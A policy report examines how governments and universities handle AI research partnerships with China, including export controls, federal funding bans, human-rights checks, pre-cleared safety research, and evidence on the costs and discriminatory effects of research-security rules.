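| A: shutdown benchmark, unlisted civilian university | Proceed after a routine partner check | No licence needed. Federal money is allowed for now | Proceed. The indicators may not apply | Pass | A listed partner would soon rule out NSF money. The proposed grant rule would rule out all federal money |
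| B: request filter, unlisted laboratory that supplies the police | Lawful unless officials require a licence. The university decides | Lawful if published. A licence may be necessary if not | Lawful, but the indicators point to refusal or changes | Refuse | Studying existing filters instead of building one, or a partner with no police customers |
| C: computing verification, institute on the Entity List | Stop unless the US grants a licence. A British one may also be necessary | Stop without a licence, which officials would probably refuse | Stop unless the US grants a licence. A Dutch one may also be necessary | Probably pass, depending on the reason for the listing | A method that uses only public information would remove most export problems, but not limits on funding |

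### Should safety research be exempt?

People who want easier rules for safety research point to interests that rival states share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, and that joint safety research might therefore succeed even if other initiatives fail. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest", at least where it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. The Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Governments could build on this agreement by exempting safety research from some controls, much as they exempted reports of software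 vulnerabilities in 2017.

The agreement, though impressive, is weaker support for an exemption than it looks. Bengio and colleagues cite the study by Bucknall and colleagues for the claim of mutual interest, but that study did not assess the benefits of cooperation. The two are also not independent, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

The list of priorities is also too broad to use as a list of safe topics. It ranges from screening orders for synthetic DNA to the effects of chatbots on mental health, and it includes harder tests of AI's ability to hack, a field where sharing a good test can mean sharing secrets. Bengio and colleagues note that worries about reliability are holding back the adoption of AI agents, which makes progress "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They mean this as a reason to fund the research, but it also means that a company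 could seek help making its shopping agent work properly and truthfully call that safety research. If safety research were exempt, many more grant applicants would describe their work that way.

Governments also use the word "safety" differently. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that "safety" suggests a danger both sides face, while "security", the term Washington now prefers, suggests an advantage to pursue. The Chinese word *anquan* means both. In China the term has also covered political control, as in the filter project, though this is changing. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, and that monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. A Chinese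 partner is therefore more likely than before to mean the same thing by "safety" as a foreign one, but a university would still have to read the proposal to check.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) offers a better test than the "safety" label. He would want even America's adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Nobody has a scale for measuring safety that way, but officials could still use the idea for clear cases. The shutdown benchmark adds almost nothing to a model's capabilities, while a method that makes an agent follow long instructions more reliably adds a lot.

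A short list of pre-cleared work would avoid most of these problems if it listed outputs rather than fields. "Evaluations" is too broad, but "published test sets that don't concern weapons, hacking or the monitoring of people" is narrow enough for a research office to apply in an afternoon. Governments could also add reviews of published research and common definitions of AI incidents to the list. It would cover Project A but not B or C.

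### Should governments ban public funding?

In the United States, policy is moving the other way. John Moolenaar, who proposed last year's failed SAFE Research Act, introduced a new bill with Senator Jim Banks on 14 May. The bill would forbid using federal research money to collaborate with anyone on US government blacklists, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, collaboration would include co-authorship, access to datasets or software, joint supervision of students, and any other arrangement that the head of a funding agency chose to include.

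Federal agencies have already acted without waiting for the bill. The Pentagon's policy for fundamental research now bars collaboration with organisations on any of the government's restricted lists (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition*, 2026). NSF followed in July, and Moolenaar called its plan "commonsense" in a committee statement the next day.

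Supporters reasonably argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay to strengthen an army that their own may have to fight, and that neither professors nor grant officers are good at predicting which research will do so. A ban based on lists is easy to apply, works the same way at every university, and still allows private funding. Some Democrats share Republicans' concern. GovCIO's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* quotes the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna as saying that American research must not become a weapon for China's army, "not quantum, not sensitive AI". His word "sensitive" leaves room for AI research that isn't sensitive, but a ban based on the partner makes no such exception.

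The lists were not designed for this purpose, and using them this way can produce perverse results. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tells its researchers that the government created the lists under different laws and for different purposes. A list-based ban would stop federal money from paying for a public shutdown test written with Fudan, but would allow it to pay for a request filter built with an unlisted police supplier. The budget office's proposal would exclude the police supplier, but only through a rule that also excludes every public university in China.

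A ban might also bring more research under export controls. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports an argument by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science that the budget office's restrictions would disqualify grant-funded work from the fundamental research exclusion. If so, a laboratory might need a licence to share controlled technology with its own Chinese students, even on a project with no foreign partner. The argument seems doubtful, because limiting how a university may spend a grant does not obviously limit what it may publish, but a cautious university lawyer might still act on it.

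Moolenaar and Banks would allow waivers for critical national security, scientific or public health interests, and agencies would have to notify Congress. A project on keeping AI under human control could qualify on any of these grounds. But Cole Donovan, a former White House science official who now works for Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that universities would probably limit their foreign work and seek federal approval only when they absolutely had to. A professor is unlikely to spend months seeking a waiver to build a benchmark with Chinese colleagues if she could build it with colleagues in Toronto.

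### Should every AI project have a human-rights check?

The request filter is the best argument for a compulsory check. It does fairly well on the four security questions, its partner isn't on any list, and in Britain and the United States it could go ahead without anyone having to consider the people whose messages it might read.

Real projects have raised the same problem. MERICS describes a 2021 study on detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video, written by a researcher at the University of Huddersfield with colleagues at Xi'an University of Posts and Telecommunications. The Xi'an university runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security. MERICS wants researchers to consider the partner, the research and its possible uses together, and a compulsory check would make sure they did.

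But a full check on the shutdown benchmark would waste time. If universities had to complete one for every project, they would soon use a standard form with standard answers, even for the police supplier's project. Limiting the duty to tools that identify or track people would save effort, but the builders of the request filter could claim the duty doesn't apply because the filter sorts text, not people.

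Universities could deal with this by asking, for every project, whether someone could use the result to identify people, follow them, or judge what they say or write. If the answer is no, the researcher records it and the check ends. If it is yes, the university investigates the partner's customers and makes a full assessment. The check would take five minutes for the shutdown benchmark. The filter would get a full assessment, however its builders described it.

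### Or should officials judge each case?

Someone has to look at what each project would transfer and who would receive it. The three projects suggest that the research area and the partner's name aren't enough to judge a project. Project C is on verification, which is among the safest areas in the ratings, yet it is the one project export law would stop. Project B's partner is on no list, but that partner should worry a university most. MERICS found that 16,386 of the European-Chinese AI papers it studied, about 44 percent, had a co-author at an institution that the Chinese military controls or has close ties with. It stresses that these links don't all carry the same risk, and some of the papers concern medicine or the environment.

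That takes time and expertise, which universities and governments are both short of. Case-by-case review also tends to delay projects so long that they are in effect refused. Zhang cites an analysis of the Wolf Amendment, the NASA restriction, which found that the effort of seeking exceptions discourages the agency's leaders from proposing even useful projects with China. The short list of pre-cleared outputs would help, because reviewers could spend their time on projects like B and C.

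Sheehan would reduce the need for review by limiting how closely the two countries cooperate. Under his "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two exchange selected information about threats and testing. If a technical exchange looks too risky, they discuss their general approach to testing instead. He also thinks Washington should refuse if Beijing offers safety work only in return for looser chip controls, because a government that does safety work as a favour won't do it well. Parallel work would suit Project C, since each side could test a verification method on its own chips and share only the results. It would suit the benchmark less well, because the Chinese and English halves have to measure the same thing.

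Every one of these schemes except a plain ban needs an office that can read a technical proposal and give an answer. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise what follows. A list of pre-cleared research would also need capable agencies behind it. Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team and the Dutch Contact Point already answer questions from universities and could keep such a list, but each would need more AI specialists, and the British team would need a remit that includes human rights.

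## Do the rules work, and what do they cost?

Universities carry out more of these checks than they did a few years ago, but nobody has measured how much harm the checks prevent. The evidence on costs is better. After 2018, US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues lost federal funding compared with similar scientists who had worked with colleagues from other foreign countries, though researchers can't trace the loss to any one rule.

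### Are universities carrying out the checks?

The fullest evidence comes from the Netherlands. For *Kennisveiligheidsbeleid versterkt* (2026), de Boer, van Vugt and colleagues asked 74 universities, colleges and research institutes to rate their own policies on a five-level scale, then interviewed 32 people at eight of them. The institutions reported progress on almost every theme. For example, the number with no specific policy on legal rules such as sanctions and export control fell from 27 in the first round of surveys to 11 in the new one. But another 36 placed themselves on the second level, where procedures exist but staff mostly apply them ad hoc, and only four reached the top two levels. At one of these, managers can't appoint anyone or start an international collaboration until the legal check is complete.

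An institution can give itself a higher rating for writing a policy that few people follow, but the interviews provide some evidence of real change. At one institution, the personnel department now flags possible risks during recruitment, whereas individual researchers used to ask the government for advice. More than half of the institutions want to do more but lack time and staff. Many researchers can't interpret the EU's dual-use regulation, and staff asked for decision trees instead of 60-page policy documents.

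About three-quarters of the institutions have a committee or contact person for ethical dilemmas in international work. Some of these committees give advice only when a researcher asks, so a research group that sees no problem with its camera project may never consult them.

Experienced institutions no longer get much from the government's Contact Point for Knowledge Security. In a separate evaluation, de Boer and colleagues found that its advice helped universities build their own procedures in the early years, but that many now consider it generic, late and no better than their own analysis. One low-risk institution received a "high risk" warning because its partner was on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's list, which the institution had already checked. The Contact Point advised another not to take data storage devices to risky countries, though the case involved no travel. Its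 answers took 19 working days on average in 2025, against a target of 15, and some took months. Universities often had to decide on job applicants before the advice arrived.

The evaluators found no case in which the Contact Point's advice was the deciding factor in abandoning a collaboration or appointment. They also found no example of an institution carrying out the safeguards it recommended. They may have missed such cases, because the 20 case files they read were anonymous and they couldn't find out what happened next. Dutch universities do turn projects down, but they seem to do so mainly on the advice of their own teams, as in the hundreds of cases the broadcaster NOS reported.

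There is less published evidence for Britain. The UK government gives no scores or response rates for its 2023 and 2025 self-assessment surveys, so readers can't tell whether universities' confidence rose a little or a lot.

American agencies and universities mostly measure their research security work by counting activity. The National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop funded by the Defense Department, reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) counts the questions its staff ask about research security and the proposals that need safeguards. Rice University counts how often academics and administrators consult its research security office. Sarah Stalker-Lehoux of NSF said that the agency handles 45,000 proposals a year and that her unit could closely review only those on quantum science, some on AI and some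 on dangerous dual-use research. Much of the AI research that NSF funds therefore gets no close security review.

### Do the checks prevent harm?

Nobody knows how many unwanted transfers the checks have prevented. Deanna Caputo of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, told the National Academies workshop that no passively collected data show whether research security measures succeed.

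It is hard to tell whether the rules work, partly because successful prevention leaves little to observe. If a university turns away a visitor from Harbin, it never learns what he would have done. Theft of fundamental research is also hard to detect, because a rival who copies a draft six months before publication leaves the original in place. Counting cases doesn't solve the problem. If a university finds ten undisclosed Chinese appointments one year and two the next, its staff may have become more honest, or its compliance office may have searched less thoroughly. Counting can also give an office that needs to justify its budget a reason to report more incidents.

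Workshop participants suggested looking for "excess simultaneity", an unusual number of cases in which two groups make the same discovery at about the same time. This method would produce many false alarms in AI, where hundreds of groups start from the same public papers. Their idea of introducing rules in stages is more promising. If NSF applied a new check to half of its AI programmes first, it could compare applications, disclosures and departures in the two halves. It still couldn't count thefts, but it would learn much more about the check's drawbacks.

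One of the workshop's organisers said the rules' effectiveness is hard to measure until the United States decides whether it wants good collaboration or less collaboration. A fall in joint papers with China would be a failure under the first aim and a success under the second.

The Dutch evaluators, De Boer and colleagues, came closest to estimating the value of prevention. The Contact Point's advice costs roughly €1 million a year, or €5,000 to €10,000 a request, excluding the time of the ministries' own experts. The evaluators took a British estimate of at least £1 billion in annual damage and scaled it down to €380 million for the smaller Dutch economy. They calculated that the advice would pay for itself if it prevented 0.27 percent of incidents, but admitted that this was a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The British estimate covers intellectual property stolen in cyberattacks, which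 advice about research partners does little to stop. The low threshold also offers little reassurance, because the evaluators had no data on incidents prevented and the true share could be zero.

A refusal may also just move a project elsewhere. Dutch institutions told de Boer and colleagues about a "waterbed" effect, in which strict rules in one EU country push projects into another.

There is even less evidence on human rights. The workshop's participants proposed dozens of measures, but none of them counts harm to people in China. The Dutch evaluation covered ethical problems as well as security, and it had no figures on how many ethical problems were averted either. Such a figure would be very hard to produce. Auditors would have to work out what the police would have built with research that a university refused to do, and they haven't managed to trace joint AI papers into police systems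 even when the research went ahead.

The United States also tried prosecution through the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that included universities and ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Thorp (2022), who edits the *Science* journals, argued in an opinion piece, *The China Initiative must end*, that there was "scant evidence" that the illegal activity the campaign uncovered justified the expense and distress. The campaign may have deterred some people whom prosecutors never heard about, but nobody has shown that it did.

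### What did scientists in the United States lose?

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey-based study of American scientists of Chinese origin, reports that a majority felt a chilling effect from the China Initiative. Some considered avoiding federal grants, especially engineers and computer scientists, and some considered leaving the country, especially junior academics and holders of federal grants. The survey is good evidence that scientists were afraid but weaker evidence that they left, because many people who consider leaving stay.

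*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used publication records from 2010 to 2021 and interviews to study the investigations into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018. It found that the investigations harmed the productivity of US scientists. NIH funds medical research, so the effect may differ in a machine-learning group that needs no patients or tissue samples.

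The most detailed estimate covers science and engineering, not only AI. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) selected 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. They matched this group with 13,685 scientists who had similar fields, career stages, funding and publication records, but whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. They then compared how each group's funding changed from 2019 onwards, so a constant difference between the groups can't explain the result.

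Scientists in the China group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than they would have if their funding had followed the other group's. Their total funding was 10.8 percent lower by the same comparison, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. They were also more likely to change research topics. Those who did so generally lost less money, but this was not true of scientists of Asian descent, early-career scientists or those in the fields most exposed to the tensions.

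By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the China group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group. In a group of 6,926, the difference is about 200 people.

The comparison removes much of the pandemic's effect, since Covid-19 disrupted both groups. But China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, so a scientist with partners in Shanghai probably lost more contact than one with partners in Berlin. Li and colleagues measure the effect of "tensions" in general and can't separate the China Initiative, the NIH investigations, visa restrictions and the trade war, which overlapped. They also can't tell scientists whose applications failed from those who stopped applying. Three of the four authors work at Chinese universities, and China's national science foundation paid for the study, but other researchers can check the result in the same database.

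The evidence on departures from computer science is weaker. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 US computer science professors of Chinese descent. About half had seven years' experience or less, and the study infers that tensions had driven out people in the middle and later stages of their careers. But growth alone could explain that share. The study finds that the group grew by around 10 percent a year, and at that rate about 49 percent of members would have joined in the past seven years even if nobody had left. To count departures, researchers would need lists of professors from earlier years.

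### Has AI collaboration fallen?

In machine learning, the share of papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes the fall to less work between China and the United States. As further evidence, it cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of joint American-Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. The number was still rising that year, and the slowdown came while the pandemic was keeping researchers at home.

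The European-Chinese count by MERICS ends in 2022, too early to show the effect of the EU Recommendation or UKRI's newer grant conditions, both from 2024.

The share of China's papers with foreign co-authors can also fall while their number rises. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that papers by authors in China alone rose from 77 to 82 percent of the country's output between 2018 and 2025. But total output more than doubled, from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million. On those figures, papers with foreign co-authors increased from about 140,000 to 230,000, while papers by authors in China alone grew faster.

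Wagner also finds that collaboration fell least where the security risk was greatest. The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and other fields close to military use, compared with 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing, dentistry and psychology. Wagner concludes that the rules ended marginal partnerships and left the valuable, sensitive ones in place.

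That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A well-aimed rule might stop the few projects on missile guidance without affecting the rest of computer science, and the field's total would barely change. AI collaboration might also have grown much faster without the rules, given how quickly the field was expanding. Wagner acknowledges that the data can't separate the effects of policy from those of the pandemic or China's domestic growth. The paper is a conference draft with some inconsistent figures. For example, it describes a doubling of China's output as a 54 percent increase.

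Wagner also suggests that researchers in China now describe their work in less sensitive terms. In a sample of computer science papers, "surveillance" became 45 percent less common after 2018 in those with a Chinese address, but 17 percent more common worldwide. If researchers are deliberately avoiding the word, a compliance officer who searches titles for it will miss relevant papers. But "drone" became more than seven times as common in the Chinese papers, which is odd if researchers were trying to avoid attention. Many of the papers may also have had no foreign co-author who could get into trouble.

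### What else keeps researchers apart?

China also limits its own researchers. A 2021 law restricts sending important data abroad, and a 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law widened the definition of spying. If a university in Nanjing refused to let traffic footage leave the country, and a joint paper with Delft never appeared as a result, the case would look the same in a publication database as a project that Delft's own compliance officer stopped. Chinese scientific bodies can also redirect researchers, as they did when they withdrew support for the NeurIPS conference in March 2026.

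*How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) found that countries published significantly more papers with Chinese colleagues after China began admitting their citizens without a visa, compared with countries whose citizens still needed one. The effect was clear in countries with weaker research systems but not statistically significant in those with stronger ones, so visas may explain less of the change in collaboration in the countries that do the most AI research. Still, a study comparing the Netherlands with the United States would have to account for visas, because China lifted its visa requirement for Dutch visitors in December 2023 but not for Americans.

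None of these studies of publications or funding isolates the effect of a particular security rule on AI research. The best of them, by Li and colleagues, gives good reason to believe that the American measures and the political climate around them harmed scientists with Chinese ties. It doesn't show how much of that harm would disappear if a government dropped, for instance, the disclosure forms.

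### What do the checks cost to run?

COGR, an association of American research universities, reports on a survey in which the average projected cost of a research security programme could exceed $250,000 a year for each institution. The figure includes new staff, infrastructure and the value of time people could have spent on other work. It is a forecast, made when most of the institutions were still waiting for federal guidance or starting to train staff and upgrade computers. It covers research security in general, not just work with China.

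The actual cost may be higher at universities that take the job seriously. Rice has a team of five for about 300 academics, according to the National Academies, and their salaries alone would probably exceed $250,000. A small college with one doubtful partner can't spread such costs over hundreds of grants.

Most of these calculations leave out researchers' time. Tam Dao, who leads research security at Rice, told the workshop that nobody had studied it. He suspected that researchers spend much of that time identifying past collaborations, particularly after an agency has asked them for safeguards. For someone who publishes 20 papers a year with large teams, that could mean checking hundreds of names.

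The research that never takes place may be a greater loss than any of these. Steven Kivelson, a Stanford physicist who opposes a ban, told China Daily that researchers in China lead the world in many aspects of his field. Citations are a rough measure of the value of such partnerships. According to Wagner, Chinese papers with foreign co-authors were cited at 1.7 to 1.9 times the world average for their field between 2018 and 2022. Papers by authors in China alone were below average in 2018 and had only just passed it by 2025. Some of that gap exists because the best Chinese scientists find foreign partners most easily, so ending a partnership would not eliminate the whole citation advantage.

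### Do the checks discriminate?

The American measures fell more heavily on scientists of Asian descent. In the study by Li and colleagues, scientists of Asian descent made up 56 percent of those with Chinese co-authors but 64 percent of those in that group who stopped publishing. The comparison group had no such excess. The researchers used software to infer ethnicity from names, which will have misclassified some people, but such errors are unlikely to explain an excess in only one group.

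NIH has partly accepted the criticism. Monica Bertagnolli, then its director, acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers, who "may feel targeted and alienated", according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research. She called this an unintended consequence and promised to work with universities to repair the relationship. Some scientists thought this didn't go far enough.

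According to de Boer and colleagues, some Dutch universities deliberately leave knowledge security to specialist coordinators, partly because they fear that putting every researcher on alert would stigmatize colleagues from risky countries. The fear is reasonable, but a professor with little training is less likely to notice when a visitor's questions have nothing to do with the project.

Even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people if the threat is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants plan to pass on secrets, and a check catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 500 innocent people. If officials checked only Chinese citizens, everyone wrongly flagged would be Chinese.

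This is a strong reason for country-neutral rules, under which everyone answers the same questions. Participants in the National Academies workshop warned against relying too much on nationality or co-authorship to measure risk, since neither shows what a person has done.

Critics of neutrality reply that it hides where the risk lies. A university wastes time if it examines a Canadian statistician as closely as a graduate of a Chinese military academy. Staff know this and give more attention to higher-risk countries. More than half of the requests to the Dutch Contact Point concerned countries with a known risk profile, though questions about other countries have become more common. A policy can therefore be neutral in its wording while the people who apply it concentrate on China without having to justify how they do so.

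Universities can meet much of this objection by asking every applicant about the same ties, such as military employers, undisclosed posts and outside funding, and investigating further only when the answers give a reason to. More Chinese applicants than Canadian ones would probably face further questions, but because of a particular laboratory or grant rather than their nationality. Outsiders would still need figures to judge whether officials were applying the rules fairly, and Britain withholds the number of Chinese applicants refused ATAS clearance.
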